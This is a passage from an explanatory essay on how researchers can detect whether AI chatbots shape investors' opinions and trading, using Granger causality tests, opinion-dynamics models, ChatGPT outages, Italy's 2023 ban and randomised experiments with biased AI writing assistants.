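| 0.8 | 1.60 | 1.36 | 15% |

The chatbot's influence on trading is the same in every row. When the correlation is 0.2, the test would detect this influence in 250 days of data only about a quarter of the time. The influence would be much easier to detect if the chatbot's answers changed slowly, although the size of the improvement would reflect the memory in A more than it would reflect b.

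An analyst who gets a null result should therefore also check the same-day correlation, which can't establish a direction but can show that there is a relationship to explain. More frequent data help more. *Granger Causality in Extremes* (2024) gives an example in which two series that affect each other after one second appear to do so simultaneously when sampled every two seconds. Hourly records of answers and trades could separate a morning's questions from an afternoon's purchases, if the operator released them.

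### Effects that something else cancels

A thermostat keeps a room at the same temperature by turning the heating up when it gets cold outside. Anyone who recorded only the heating and the room temperature would find no correlation and might conclude that the heating has no effect on the temperature. *A causation coefficient and taxonomy of correlation/causation relationships* (2017) traces the analogy to the economist Milton Friedman, who used it to describe a central bank controlling the money supply.

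Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, simulated a simple controller that held a quantity steady against random disturbances. The controller's output acted directly on the quantity, but the correlation between them was 0.002. The output's correlation with the disturbances, which the controller did not measure, was −0.999. Longer records would not have changed this pattern. It also persisted when the controller's effect was slightly delayed, even when Kennaway compared values at different times. These results are correlations, not Granger tests, but a Granger test can also fail to detect a direct influence in this way.

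Suppose that heavy buying of the bus company's shares tends to continue the next day, and that the operator dislikes such surges and makes the chatbot more cautious after them:

J(t) = 0.5 × J(t−1) + 0.5 × A(t) + v(t)

A(t) = −J(t−1) + e(t)

Here A is measured from its usual level, and e is the part of the answers that the operator doesn't control. Putting the second equation into the first gives

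J(t) = 0.5 × e(t) + v(t)

Half of yesterday's surge would carry over to today, but the cautious answers remove exactly that half. If e and v are white noise, neither past answers nor past trading can forecast J. The reverse test would show that J Granger-causes A, so the analyst would probably report that the chatbot merely reacts to investors. But without the operator's rule, the variance of J would be a third higher and surges would last for days.

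The algebra is a one-variable version of an argument in *Granger-Causality and Policy Ineffectiveness* (Buiter, 1986). Buiter was replying to Granger, who had accepted the logic of the earlier paper but called its framework "academic, sterile and quite unrealistic". Granger objected, among other things, that governments control their instruments imperfectly and know things the public doesn't. Buiter added both features to the equations, and the policy still did not Granger-cause its target.

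Buiter also writes that the result holds whatever the delays, which seems too strong. If the answers take a day to affect trading, the first equation contains A(t−1) in place of A(t), and the uncontrolled part of yesterday's answers, e(t−1), helps to forecast today's J. The test can then detect the influence, unless the operator controls the answers so exactly that e is zero. The imperfect control that Granger raised as an objection would therefore help the analyst here.

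A tool that stabilises the economy well may look like the least important one in a Granger causality test. Keating and Smith (2018), in *The Optimal Monetary Instrument and the (Mis)Use of Causality Tests*, generated data from a model economy and compared four tools its central bank could use. Three Granger-caused both output and prices at extremely high levels of significance. The fourth, a measure of money called the Divisia index, stabilised inflation better than the others but did not Granger-cause prices.

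One way around this is to look for the influence where nobody is offsetting it. Rowe (2005) argues that US money should not Granger-cause US output if the central bank uses it to smooth that output, but that it should Granger-cause output in Hong Kong, whose currency is fixed to the dollar and whose economy the US central bank has no reason to smooth. Similarly, if an operator adjusts its chatbot to calm trading in one country, an analyst would do better to study investors elsewhere who use the same model.

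Other people's trades can hide an AI's influence without anyone intending it. If small investors follow a chatbot's advice to buy a stock, professional traders may sell them the same number of shares at almost the same price. An analyst who uses share returns as a stand-in for judgement would find no effect, although the small investors now own shares they would not otherwise have bought.

### Opinions that move closer together

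J is a total or an average, so it can stay the same while individual opinions change a lot. If half of investors rate the company at 0 and half at 1, the average is 0.5. If a chatbot then persuades all of them to rate it at 0.5, the average doesn't change.

An AI system can have this effect without favouring any opinion, according to a model from the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, an AI research institute in Germany. In Wu, Abebe and Mendler-Dünner (2026), in *Opinion Dynamics in Learning Systems*, a platform predicts what each person thinks and shows them content to match. Each person has an innate opinion between 0 and 1, and every round has three steps:

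1. The platform's prediction influences the person. Their starting opinion is (1 − β) × innate opinion + β × prediction.
2. People talk. At each step of the conversation, a person's new opinion is (1 − α) × their starting opinion + α × the average opinion of their friends. This is a standard model that Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990.
3. The platform observes the opinions that result and uses them as its predictions for the next round.

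β is a person's susceptibility to the platform and α their susceptibility to friends. The researchers call the third step perfect prediction, since the platform records each person's latest opinion exactly and adds no slant of its own.

In an example with an α of 0.25, a β of 0.5 and one step of conversation per round, two friends have innate opinions of 0.2 and 0.8. The first predictions equal the innate opinions, so the friends start the first round at 0.2 and 0.8, and talking brings them to 0.35 and 0.65. The platform now predicts 0.35 and 0.65. These predictions carry the effect of the first conversation into the second round by moving the friends' starting opinions to 0.275 and 0.725, and talking then brings them to about 0.39 and 0.61. Without the platform, the friends would start every round at 0.2 and 0.8 and end it at 0.35 and 0.65.

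Talking halves the gap between them, so the gap G at which they settle satisfies

G = 0.5 × ((1 − β) × 0.6 + β × G)

| Susceptibility to platform (β) | Final gap | Average opinion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.006 | 0.5 |

Wu and colleagues prove that in any connected network where everyone has the same number of friends and the same α and β, both between 0 and 1, the average opinion stays at the average innate opinion while the variance falls as β rises. They also prove that opinions approach complete agreement as β approaches 1, even if people have different numbers of friends. In the Friedkin-Johnsen model alone, by contrast, people who give some weight to their differing initial opinions keep disagreeing. When some people have more friends than others, the average can also move, so a test on J might detect part of the effect.

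The researchers also ran simulations on a network of 2,163 users of the social network Pokec, using what people had written about smoking in their profiles as innate opinions. The variance fell almost to zero within 30 rounds, both with perfect prediction and with three less accurate methods. But they set β at around 0.9, so the platform's prediction counted about nine times as much as a person's innate opinion. The changes in opinion were simulated rather than observed in real people, and the researchers didn't estimate β for any actual platform.

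The model is therefore good evidence that accurate predictions could draw opinions together, but weak evidence about how much they do. *How predictions drive consensus* (ELLIS Institute Tübingen, 2026), a summary by two of the researchers, goes further and calls the mechanism "a primary driver of unexplained homogenization observed in networks". Supporting that claim would require measurements of real people. The platform in the model also differs from a chatbot, which need not predict its users' opinions. However, a chatbot that gave everyone the same answer would draw their opinions together more directly.

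The researchers also let the platform push one person towards a fixed opinion in a network where everyone knows everyone. This also moved a person with a β of zero, through their friends, and moved them further when the friends' β was higher. If non-users pick up the chatbot's views from users, the two groups will look alike, and an analyst may conclude too quickly that the chatbot has no effect.

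### Testing for disagreement

Granger's practical version of the test compares forecasts of an average. Chamberlain (1982), in *The General Equivalence of Granger and Sims Causality*, uses a stricter condition for concluding that A does not cause J. Past A must add no information about J to what J's own past provides, not even about how widely J will vary.

The simplest way to apply this to opinions is to replace J with a measure of disagreement. With a daily poll that asks people to rate the bus company from 0 to 1, the analyst can calculate the variance of the ratings, D, and estimate

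D(t) = c + a × D(t−1) + b × U(t−1) + error

where U is the number of people who used the chatbot. The lean of the answers is a poor choice here, because the answers in the opinion model have no overall lean that could explain the narrowing. A negative b would mean that people tend to agree more after days of heavy use. In the example of the two friends, a test on the average would have nothing to find, whereas a test on D could detect a rise in β if it followed a rise in use.

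Without individual ratings, the analyst can square the errors from a forecast of J and test whether past A or U helps to predict the squares. This shows whether J becomes steadier or more erratic from day to day, but it doesn't measure disagreement. Investors could disagree strongly while their total buying and selling stayed steady. The trading imbalance became less steady during ChatGPT outages, but that is not evidence about how much investors disagreed.

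Measuring disagreement takes a fairly large poll. If ratings are roughly normally distributed, the variance estimated from a poll of 400 people is typically off by about 7%, enough to hide a daily change of 1% or 2%. Tests on disagreement also fail to detect constant influence. Once the two friends have settled at a gap of 0.20, the gap stops changing, and the regression treats it as the baseline even though it would be 0.30 without the platform.

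### What a null result can support

A null result is most useful for showing how large an effect could be. Suppose the average lean has a standard deviation of 0.2 from day to day, one-lag forecasts of J are typically off by 0.1, and the analyst has 250 days of data. The standard error of A's multiplier is then about 0.1 / (0.2 × √250) ≈ 0.03. If the estimate is 0.01, the p-value is about 0.75, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.05 to 0.07.

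The interval implies that answers 0.2 more favourable than usual raised the next day's trading balance by at most about 0.014, which is small compared with the rise of 0.2 in the original example. With 25 observations, the limit would be about 0.04, three times as high. Before running the test, the operator could state how large an effect would matter, then claim a reassuring result only if the whole interval was below that size.

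The limit covers next-day effects of changes in the answers. If investors respond to a constant lean as they do to one unusually favourable day, it also extends to a constant lean. Multiplying 0.07 by the average lean of 0.5 then gives a daily push of at most 0.035 before any carry-over, which would rule out the push of 0.07 in the flat-line example. But investors might learn to discount a constant lean, or come to trust it more over several months.

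The test also assumes a straight-line response. If very favourable and very unfavourable answers both draw attention to the company, and attention leads people to buy, their effects can offset each other and leave a multiplier near zero. The analyst could check for this by adding the square of A to the regression.

Finally, unrecorded news can hide an effect as well as create a false one. Suppose the chatbot reassures users whenever bad news about the company breaks, and this stops some of them from selling. Favourable answers then tend to coincide with bad news, and if the analyst has no record of the news, its effect can cancel the chatbot's in the regression. An operator who cites a null result therefore has to defend White and Lu's condition of conditional exogeneity as carefully as a critic who cites a positive result.

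## Outages, bans and experiments

On an ordinary day, people may ask a chatbot about a bus company for the same reasons they buy its shares, and no set of controls is sure to capture those reasons. A software fault that takes the chatbot offline stops people from using it but has nothing to do with the company, and the news continues as before. If trading changes during the outage, the news is unlikely to explain the change.

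An interruption can therefore distinguish the two versions of the common-driver example, which produce identical records while the chatbot is running. J has a variance of 2 in both, but 0.5 of it comes from the chatbot's answers in the version where investors follow them. Taking the chatbot offline for a day sets A to zero. The next day, J still has a variance of 2 if investors ignore the chatbot, but only 1.5 if they follow it.

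Interruptions can also reveal a lean that never changes. In the flat-line example, the chatbot's constant lean of 0.5 keeps J, the balance of small investors' trading, at about 0.11, and Granger's test detects nothing. After a day without the chatbot, J would average about 0.04. With 21 such outages, each compared with five ordinary days, the standard error of the gap would be about 0.024, so the gap of 0.07 would be fairly easy to see.

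### Timing, switching and comparison periods

An outage is informative only if its timing is unrelated to the market. If a crash in share prices sent so many people to ChatGPT that its servers failed, the outage would coincide with heavy trading because the crash caused both. Xiaoxue He used OpenAI's incident reports to identify the causes of 11 of the 21 outages in that study. They included database problems, software bugs, login failures and a power failure at a cloud company's data centre. None has an obvious link to share prices. OpenAI did not disclose the causes of the other ten.

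The power failure raises a different worry, because a cloud company's failure may also disrupt brokers and news sites. *AIDA* (2026), a registry of AI outages, excludes cloud failures and checks the remaining outages for wider disruption. It tracks cryptocurrency trading bots that exploit price gaps between exchanges or place orders just before and after someone else's. Bots already in operation kept trading within a few percent of their usual rates during AI outages. A sharp drop would have suggested that something wider than the AI service had failed. However, the check covers only cryptocurrency, so it provides little evidence about brokers in the share market.

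Investors who lose ChatGPT can open another chatbot. If a fraction s of them immediately switch to a tool that serves them equally well, the measured effect of an outage is only 1 − s times the effect of losing all AI tools. If half switch, a measured 5% fall in trading would imply a 10% fall without any AI. Xiaoxue He therefore treats the estimates from ChatGPT outages as a lower bound on the effect of AI access. Switching causes no error in estimates of what ChatGPT adds to the alternatives.

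One solution is to study outages that affect several providers. LeCompte's *Do LLM Outages Affect the Stock Market?* describes a March 2026 paper by Runjing Lu, Yongxin Xu and Luka Vulicevic that uses outages at ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini from March 2023 to November 2025. The three account for nearly 80% of use. The researchers distinguish severe outages at one provider from outages at more than one, and focus on those that coincide with company news and continue past the close of the New York Stock Exchange. They compare each company's return with that of a portfolio of similar shares.

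If investors switch easily between providers, an outage at one should barely change how prices respond to news, while an outage at several should change it more. However, providers that depend on the same cloud company may be more likely to fail together, which makes it more important to screen for wider failures.

Finally, the comparison period has to show what trading would have been like without the outage. Xiaoxue He compares trading in each share during an outage with trading in the same share at the same time on the five previous trading days, leaving out any period that overlaps another outage. This accounts for lunchtime lulls and permanent differences between companies, but it can't guarantee that the outage day was otherwise typical. With only a couple of dozen outages, a few unusually quiet afternoons could affect the average.

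### Trading during ChatGPT outages

In *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) studied eight major ChatGPT outages between February and August 2023, lasting from about 18 minutes to four hours. Lee, in an interview with Cheng (*Accounting for AI in the stock market*), reports that trading in US shares fell by roughly 6% of its average volume. Chong, in an article about Lin's work on the same study (*Generative AI and the stock market*), reports a fall of roughly 10%.

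The details make the finding more convincing than the size of the fall alone. Trading volume dropped about 30 minutes after an outage began. Chong reports that the researchers inferred investors were using ChatGPT to digest information, not to place orders. The fall was larger for companies that had released news just before or during the outage, and for those with more institutional shareholders that trade often. A generally quiet afternoon would not obviously produce this pattern.

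Xiaoxue He used a longer list of 21 outages in 2023 and 2024, averaging about 101 minutes, and looked only at small investors. Their trading volume fell by 5.6%, the figure given at the start, and their number of trades fell by 6.3%. The sample has 1.56 million observations on 2,340 shares, but they all come from the same 21 outages, so the estimate is less precise than it would be with that many independent observations. The 95% confidence interval for the fall in volume is about 1% to 10%.

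The fall in volume was similar when Xiaoxue He excluded days with company news, four outages that coincided with major economic announcements, or outages shorter than 30 minutes. A placebo test that dated each outage one day earlier showed no significant fall. But the placebo estimates were also negative, with p-values of about 0.18 for volume and 0.10 for the number of trades, so the test is only mildly reassuring.

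The study also tests whether ChatGPT makes investors think alike. Three measures of disagreement about individual shares rose during outages. All three are based on trading that is heavier than expected from the market or the share's own history. This is an indirect measure of opinion, and it is harder to interpret here because small investors were trading less during the outages.

The evidence that shares moved together less during ChatGPT outages is easier to interpret. Xiaoxue He used principal component analysis, which finds the common pattern that accounts for the most variation in a set of series. Within industries, this pattern accounted for 14.1% of the variation in five-minute returns during outages, compared with 20.8% in the comparison periods. For the whole market, the figures were 11.4% and 17.0%.

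The imbalance between buying and selling became less steady during outages, but its size did not change detectably. Xiaoxue He takes this as a sign that ChatGPT normally coordinates investors. But a chatbot that made everyone bullish one hour and bearish the next would also coordinate them, and it would make the imbalance less steady.

A bigger problem is that any quiet market would also tend to show lower volume, smaller price swings and shares moving together less. Small investors make up an estimated 17% or so of US share trading, so a 5.6% fall in their volume removes only about 1% of the total. That seems very unlikely to explain why volatility common to the whole market was 27.5% lower during the outages. Some outages may have fallen on calm days. Xiaoxue He partly allows for this by controlling for each share's intraday volatility in the regressions on trading volume, which makes the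 fall in volume more credible than the fall in volatility.

### Answers that users could not reach

Outages say more about content when researchers also know what the AI would have told people. A researcher can reconstruct this by giving a model the same news later. Let A*(t) be the lean of the reconstructed answers, and let Off(t) be 1 on days when the chatbot was down and 0 otherwise:

J(t) = c + a × J(t−1) + b × A*(t−1) + d × Off(t−1) + g × A*(t−1) × Off(t−1) + error

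If A* forecasts J only because both follow the news, it should forecast J equally well during an outage, so g is zero. If investors act on the answers, the link disappears when they can't get any, so g equals −b.

The comparison of AI sentiment with the trades of short sellers and small investors, described earlier, included a similar test. WashU Olin's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025) reports that small investors' trades began to align with AI sentiment almost immediately after ChatGPT's release, and that the alignment fell away during outages. Its disappearance during outages is better evidence of influence than the alignment itself, because ordinary news continued while ChatGPT was down. It also concerns the direction of trades, which a fall in trading volume does not.

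Cheng, Hu and Li's *When Machines Disagree* (2026) applied the same logic to differences between AI models. They gave six models 133,867 headlines about US companies from 2023 and 2024 and asked how each headline would affect the company's share price over the next day, week and month. The models often disagreed. When the cinema chain AMC sold its stake in a Saudi joint venture, four judged the news good for the next day's price and two judged it bad.

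Shares that the models disagreed about more tended to have lower returns later. The researchers explain this with an argument from the economist Edward Miller. Optimists can easily buy a share, but pessimists who don't own it have to borrow it before they can sell, which may be costly or impossible. The price then reflects the optimists' views and tends to fall back. If investors rely on different models, they will disagree when the models do.

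When ChatGPT was working, a one-standard-deviation increase in disagreement among models was followed by returns about 0.16 percentage points lower over the second to fifth trading days. During outages, the difference was 67% smaller, at about 0.05 points. News that is hard to interpret could make models disagree and share prices fall even if no investor used AI, but there is no obvious reason for that link to weaken when ChatGPT is down.

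The two-thirds reduction is surprisingly large, however. About 80% of the headlines came out overnight, and Cheng, Hu and Li matched those to overnight outages. An investor who found ChatGPT down at midnight could often try again before the market opened.

The findings on six models suggest that AI's effect on disagreement may depend on how many chatbots people use and how much those chatbots' views differ. When one chatbot dominates, its users' opinions may converge. As people spread across several chatbots with different views, AI could instead divide investors into camps, even if each chatbot influences its own users as strongly as before.

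### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Outages end within hours, but Italians lost access to ChatGPT for four weeks. On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to limit its use of Italians' personal data, after a security fault exposed some users' chat histories. OpenAI blocked Italian internet addresses the next day and restored the service on 28 April. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023) explain in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* that the decision concerned privacy and came largely as a surprise.

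The ban also allows a better comparison than an outage does. Analysts in Italy lost access to ChatGPT, but foreign analysts covering the same Italian companies did not. News about a company reached both groups at the same time, so it can't easily explain a gap between them. The researchers located analysts by the country codes of their office telephone numbers.

*The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found that analysts in Italy issued fewer earnings forecasts during the ban than foreign analysts of the same companies. The drop was larger among analysts whose earlier reports looked more like AI-written text and among those with a technical background. Forecasts also became less accurate and relied more on industry-wide information.

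An earnings forecast measures judgement more directly than a trade does, because the analyst states a belief about O and the company later reports the true figure. The fall in accuracy therefore shows that access to ChatGPT affected the quality of analysts' judgement, but not whether ChatGPT had been making them more optimistic or more pessimistic.

Some people probably got around the block. Bertomeu and colleagues cite research in which Italian programmers' output recovered within days as searches for tools that disguise a user's location increased. Large companies may have stopped their staff from using such tools. As with switching, any workaround would make the measured effects smaller than those of a complete ban.

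During the ban, shares in Italian companies with more work that ChatGPT could do or assist lost about 9% relative to less exposed companies, in a comparison with similar European firms. This result is harder to interpret, because investors may have expected lower productivity or stricter regulation regardless of anything they had read in ChatGPT's answers. The exposed companies' shares did not recover noticeably in the two months after the service returned, and Bertomeu and colleagues suggest that the ban may have damaged confidence in those companies' long-term prospects.

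The ban may have affected small investors' choices too. Xiaoxue He summarises a study by Even-Tov and colleagues in which investors' holdings became more correlated and their portfolios more volatile during the ban, while their abnormal performance did not change. This is consistent with ChatGPT encouraging people to diversify, as the AI assistant in Baldinger's study seemed to do. But there was only one ban, in one country, so anything else that affected Italians differently that April could distort these results.

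### Better-informed prices or shared overreaction

Researchers disagree about whether access to ChatGPT makes share prices more accurate. The outage studies found similar changes in the market but explained them differently. The ban had the opposite effect on the bid-ask spread, the gap between a share's buying and selling prices.

| | Eight outages, 2023 | 21 outages, 2023–24 | Italy's ban, 2023 |
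|---|---|---|---|
| Main change | Total volume down about 6% | Small investors' volume down 5.6% | Fewer and less accurate forecasts |
| Bid-ask spread | Narrower | Narrower by 2.5% to 4.4% | Wider |
| Price movements | Smaller | Smaller | Larger after earnings news |
| Usual effect of ChatGPT, in the researchers' view | Informed trading | Shared overreaction | Better processing of information |

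In an earlier draft of their paper, Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2024) reported that the spread fell during the eight outages. Dealers widen the spread when they fear trading with people who know more than they do. A short outage may remove some well-informed traders and so reduce the dealers' risk. A four-week ban also reduces what analysts publish, which can widen the gap between investors who have other sources and those who don't. The difference in length could therefore explain the opposite results, although none of these studies tests this.

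The dispute over accuracy is harder to resolve with data from the outage itself, because informed traders and overexcited ones both move prices. Later prices are better evidence. A price should stay near its new level if traders have learned something true about the company, and move back if they have overreacted.

Cheng, Lin and Zhao used the fall in each company's trading volume during ChatGPT outages to estimate how much investors relied on ChatGPT to trade its shares. They report that such trading makes prices more informative about companies in the long run. *Generative AI and Asset Management* (Sheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) also finds informed use among professionals. Hedge funds that adopted generative AI earned abnormal returns 3% to 5% a year higher than other hedge funds (2% to 4% in another version of the paper). The researchers also used ChatGPT outages to examine this result.

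Xiaoxue He instead tracked prices after small investors had sold heavily. In the comparison periods, prices fell further over the 15 minutes after heavy selling but rose over the next three to five days. This reversal was weaker when the selling happened during an outage, which suggests that ChatGPT had contributed to an overreaction.

The evidence for that last step is fairly weak. Most of the differences between outages and other periods are significant only at the 10% level, although one is stronger after Xiaoxue He removes selling predictable from earlier trades and returns. The results for buying also go in the opposite direction. In slides from June 2026, heavy buying during outages was followed by significantly lower returns over three days (t = −2.79), but heavy buying in the comparison periods was not. This suggests that investors overreacted more when they bought without ChatGPT.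 The paper itself, dated March, reports no significant outage effect for buying.

Each account could still be right about a different group of investors. According to Chong, trading volume fell more among institutions than among small investors during the eight outages. Professionals might use ChatGPT to get through long company filings, while small investors might use it for quick opinions on which shares to sell.

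The answer may also change over time. Cheng told Lee that prices improved when relatively few people traded with ChatGPT, and that if everyone relied on one tool there would "only be one voice in the market". *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* presents a similar idea as a model, in which wider use at first brings more information into prices but also makes traders' errors more alike, and beyond some point the second effect is larger. The paper also finds signs of slower price discovery during outages, which would mean the market had not yet passed that point in that period. Splitting the 21 outages by year would be a simple way to look for a change, though each half would contain few events.

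### What access leaves unanswered

An outage removes every answer at once, so it can't show the effect of any particular answer. Even a neutral chatbot would increase trading if it summarised company reports quickly, and trading volume would fall during outages.

Outages are also too short to show slow persuasion. A two-hour outage will not make someone forget what a chatbot has told them about electric buses every week for a year. Investors may also delay their trades until the service returns, and a comparison confined to the outage would count those trades as lost.

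Less trading also does not necessarily mean that investors' judgement has changed. An investor who has already decided to buy may wait because they normally use ChatGPT to draft a summary for their spouse. Polling investors during an outage would be more informative, but outages are unexpected, so the poll would have to be running already.

### Biased suggestions in an experiment

Experiments can vary what an AI writes while people continue to use it. In an early example, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 people wrote a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an AI assistant that the researchers had set to argue for or against. The assistant's position affected both what participants wrote, as judged by 500 other people, and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

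In March 2026, some of the same researchers reported two further experiments in *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues*, published in *Science Advances*. Dolan (2026) explains in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* that the 2,582 participants wrote short essays in a custom word processor. Those with the AI assistant saw suggestions of about 24 words as they typed and could press the tab key to add them to the essay.

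In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in education. One group had no help, one received suggestions from GPT-3.5 that favoured the tests, and one read a list of the AI's arguments before writing. On a five-point scale, the group given suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than the unaided group. The list had a smaller effect, so the arguments alone don't explain the whole shift.

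About 30% of participants with the assistant accepted none of its suggestions, but their opinions also moved towards its position. This comparison is less reliable than the main one because participants chose whether to accept suggestions. Still, people who reject arguments for testing are probably more likely to oppose it already, which would make a shift towards supporting it harder to detect. A usage-weighted signal that counted only accepted suggestions would miss this influence.

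The second experiment measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote. Each wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking, and the suggestions came from GPT-4. Participants who saw biased suggestions moved from their earlier opinions towards the AI's position, while the control group did not. Warning people about the bias before they wrote made no difference, nor did telling them afterwards.

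Few participants noticed that the AI had influenced them. About three-quarters of those who had AI help called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Asking users whether a chatbot has influenced them is therefore a poor substitute for an experiment.

These results are strong evidence that content can change stated opinions, because the researchers randomly assigned who saw the suggestions. They are weaker evidence about ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately biased the assistant and measured opinions soon after the writing task. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are also well behind the models people use now. Science News quotes one of the researchers, Mor Naaman, as saying that moving 20,000 people in Pennsylvania could flip an election. But a half-point shift on a survey about school tests may fade within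 weeks, and even a lasting shift might not change anyone's vote.

### Analysts and the ESG lean

In *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models*, Tong Li and Luping Yu studied share analysts outside the laboratory. They first measured how ten AI models view companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) records by giving the models questions from surveys of human investors and collecting 100 responses from each model to each question.

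The models were more favourable to ESG than people were. On a scale from 0 to 4, they gave environmental and social issues an average financial importance of 2.84, compared with 2.29 among professional fund managers. A third of the fund managers would not give up any return for better environmental and social results, but none of the ten models took that position. The models also agreed with one another far more closely. Their forecasts of long-term annual returns had a standard deviation of less than one percentage point, compared with four or five points among small investors.

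Li and Yu then examined more than 36,000 analyst reports from 2023 and 2024, using an AI-text detector to identify when analysts had started using AI. After adopting it, analysts wrote more about ESG and were more likely to recommend buying companies with high ESG scores. They also became more optimistic about those companies relative to other analysts, and slightly less optimistic about companies with low scores.

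That difference matters more than the rise in favourable recommendations. If AI adopters had just become more optimistic, their opinions of all companies should have improved. The change matches the lean that Li and Yu had measured in the models. A Granger test on the answers would miss a steady lean like this one. Li and Yu could detect it only because analysts began using AI at different times.

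But the analysts chose when to adopt AI. A brokerage might introduce an AI tool and a new ESG policy in the same month, or analysts who were becoming interested in ESG might use AI to help write about it. The detection program may also make mistakes, and AI-written text in a report doesn't prove that the AI shaped its recommendation.

Italy's ban would allow a further check. If the models had been making analysts favour companies with high ESG scores, recommendations from analysts in Italy should have become less favourable to those companies during April 2023, relative to recommendations from foreign analysts. Analysts change their recommendations infrequently and the ban lasted four weeks, so the check would detect only a large effect. A positive result would still be valuable because the regulator, not the analysts, chose the date.

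### Randomly varied answers and recorded judgement

Researchers can study real markets during outages, but they don't control the answers users receive. They do control the answers in the autocomplete experiments, which record only individual opinions. A chatbot's operator could combine the two approaches by randomly varying the answers that real users receive and then measuring what those users believe and do.

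For the bus company, the operator could write two accurate versions of each answer. One would begin with the company's orders and the other with the risk of battery fires, and only the second would point out that a report of a new order was unconfirmed. The operator would randomly assign each user to one of three groups for a month, with two groups receiving one version each and the third receiving only links to sources. Comparing the first two groups would measure the effect of the answers' content, and comparing either with the third would measure the effect of receiving an AI answer instead of links.

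Every week, the operator would ask a sample of users from each group to rate the company from 0 to 1 and, with their permission, obtain records of their trades. The analysis should keep everyone in their randomly assigned group, including people who stopped using the chatbot. Otherwise, if users who disliked the cautious answers left, the answers would seem to have persuaded those who remained.

With 5,000 people per version and a standard deviation of 0.25 in individual ratings, the standard error of the difference would be 0.005. The news could not explain a gap of 0.02, because the same events would have been in the news for both groups. The results should also include the variance of the ratings, since a chatbot can reduce disagreement without changing the average.

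Randomising individuals works less well for measuring aggregate judgement, because users in different groups talk to each other and see the same share price, which either group's purchases can raise. Assigning whole towns to a version would keep most conversations within one group, but the estimate would be less precise. If the trading balance has a standard deviation of 0.1 across towns, splitting 100 towns equally would give a standard error of 0.02 for the difference between the groups. Towns would also still share one share price, so this design works better for polls and local votes than for trading.

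Another option is to give everyone the same version each day and let a coin toss decide which. Let Z(t) be +1 on days with the favourable version and −1 on days with the cautious one:

J(t) = c + a × J(t−1) + β × Z(t−1) + error

This is a Granger test, but the coin toss allows a causal interpretation. No news report, plan to buy or earlier trade can affect the toss, so White and Lu's condition of conditional exogeneity holds by design. The analyst has to test Z rather than A, the average lean, because A still depends partly on what people ask.

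If the two versions had average leans of 0.7 and 0.3, and investors responded as in the flat-line example, J would differ by 0.14 × 0.4 = 0.056 on the following day. With 250 days and forecast errors of about 0.1, the standard error would be about 0.013. The test would almost certainly detect the effect, which it could not do while the lean stayed at 0.5. If the effect of answers lasts several days, the operator could toss the coin once a week instead, or the analyst could include more lags of Z.

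The main obstacle is ethical. Users who ask about an investment expect the best answer the operator can give, and an experiment on a small company's shares could cost people money. The operator would need users' consent, outside review and a rule for stopping early, and both versions of the answer would have to be true and useful. This limits how much the answers can differ, and smaller differences require more users or more days to detect. A laboratory market in which paid volunteers trade shares in fictional companies would allow larger differences, but the stakes would be lower and the volunteers would know they were in an experiment.
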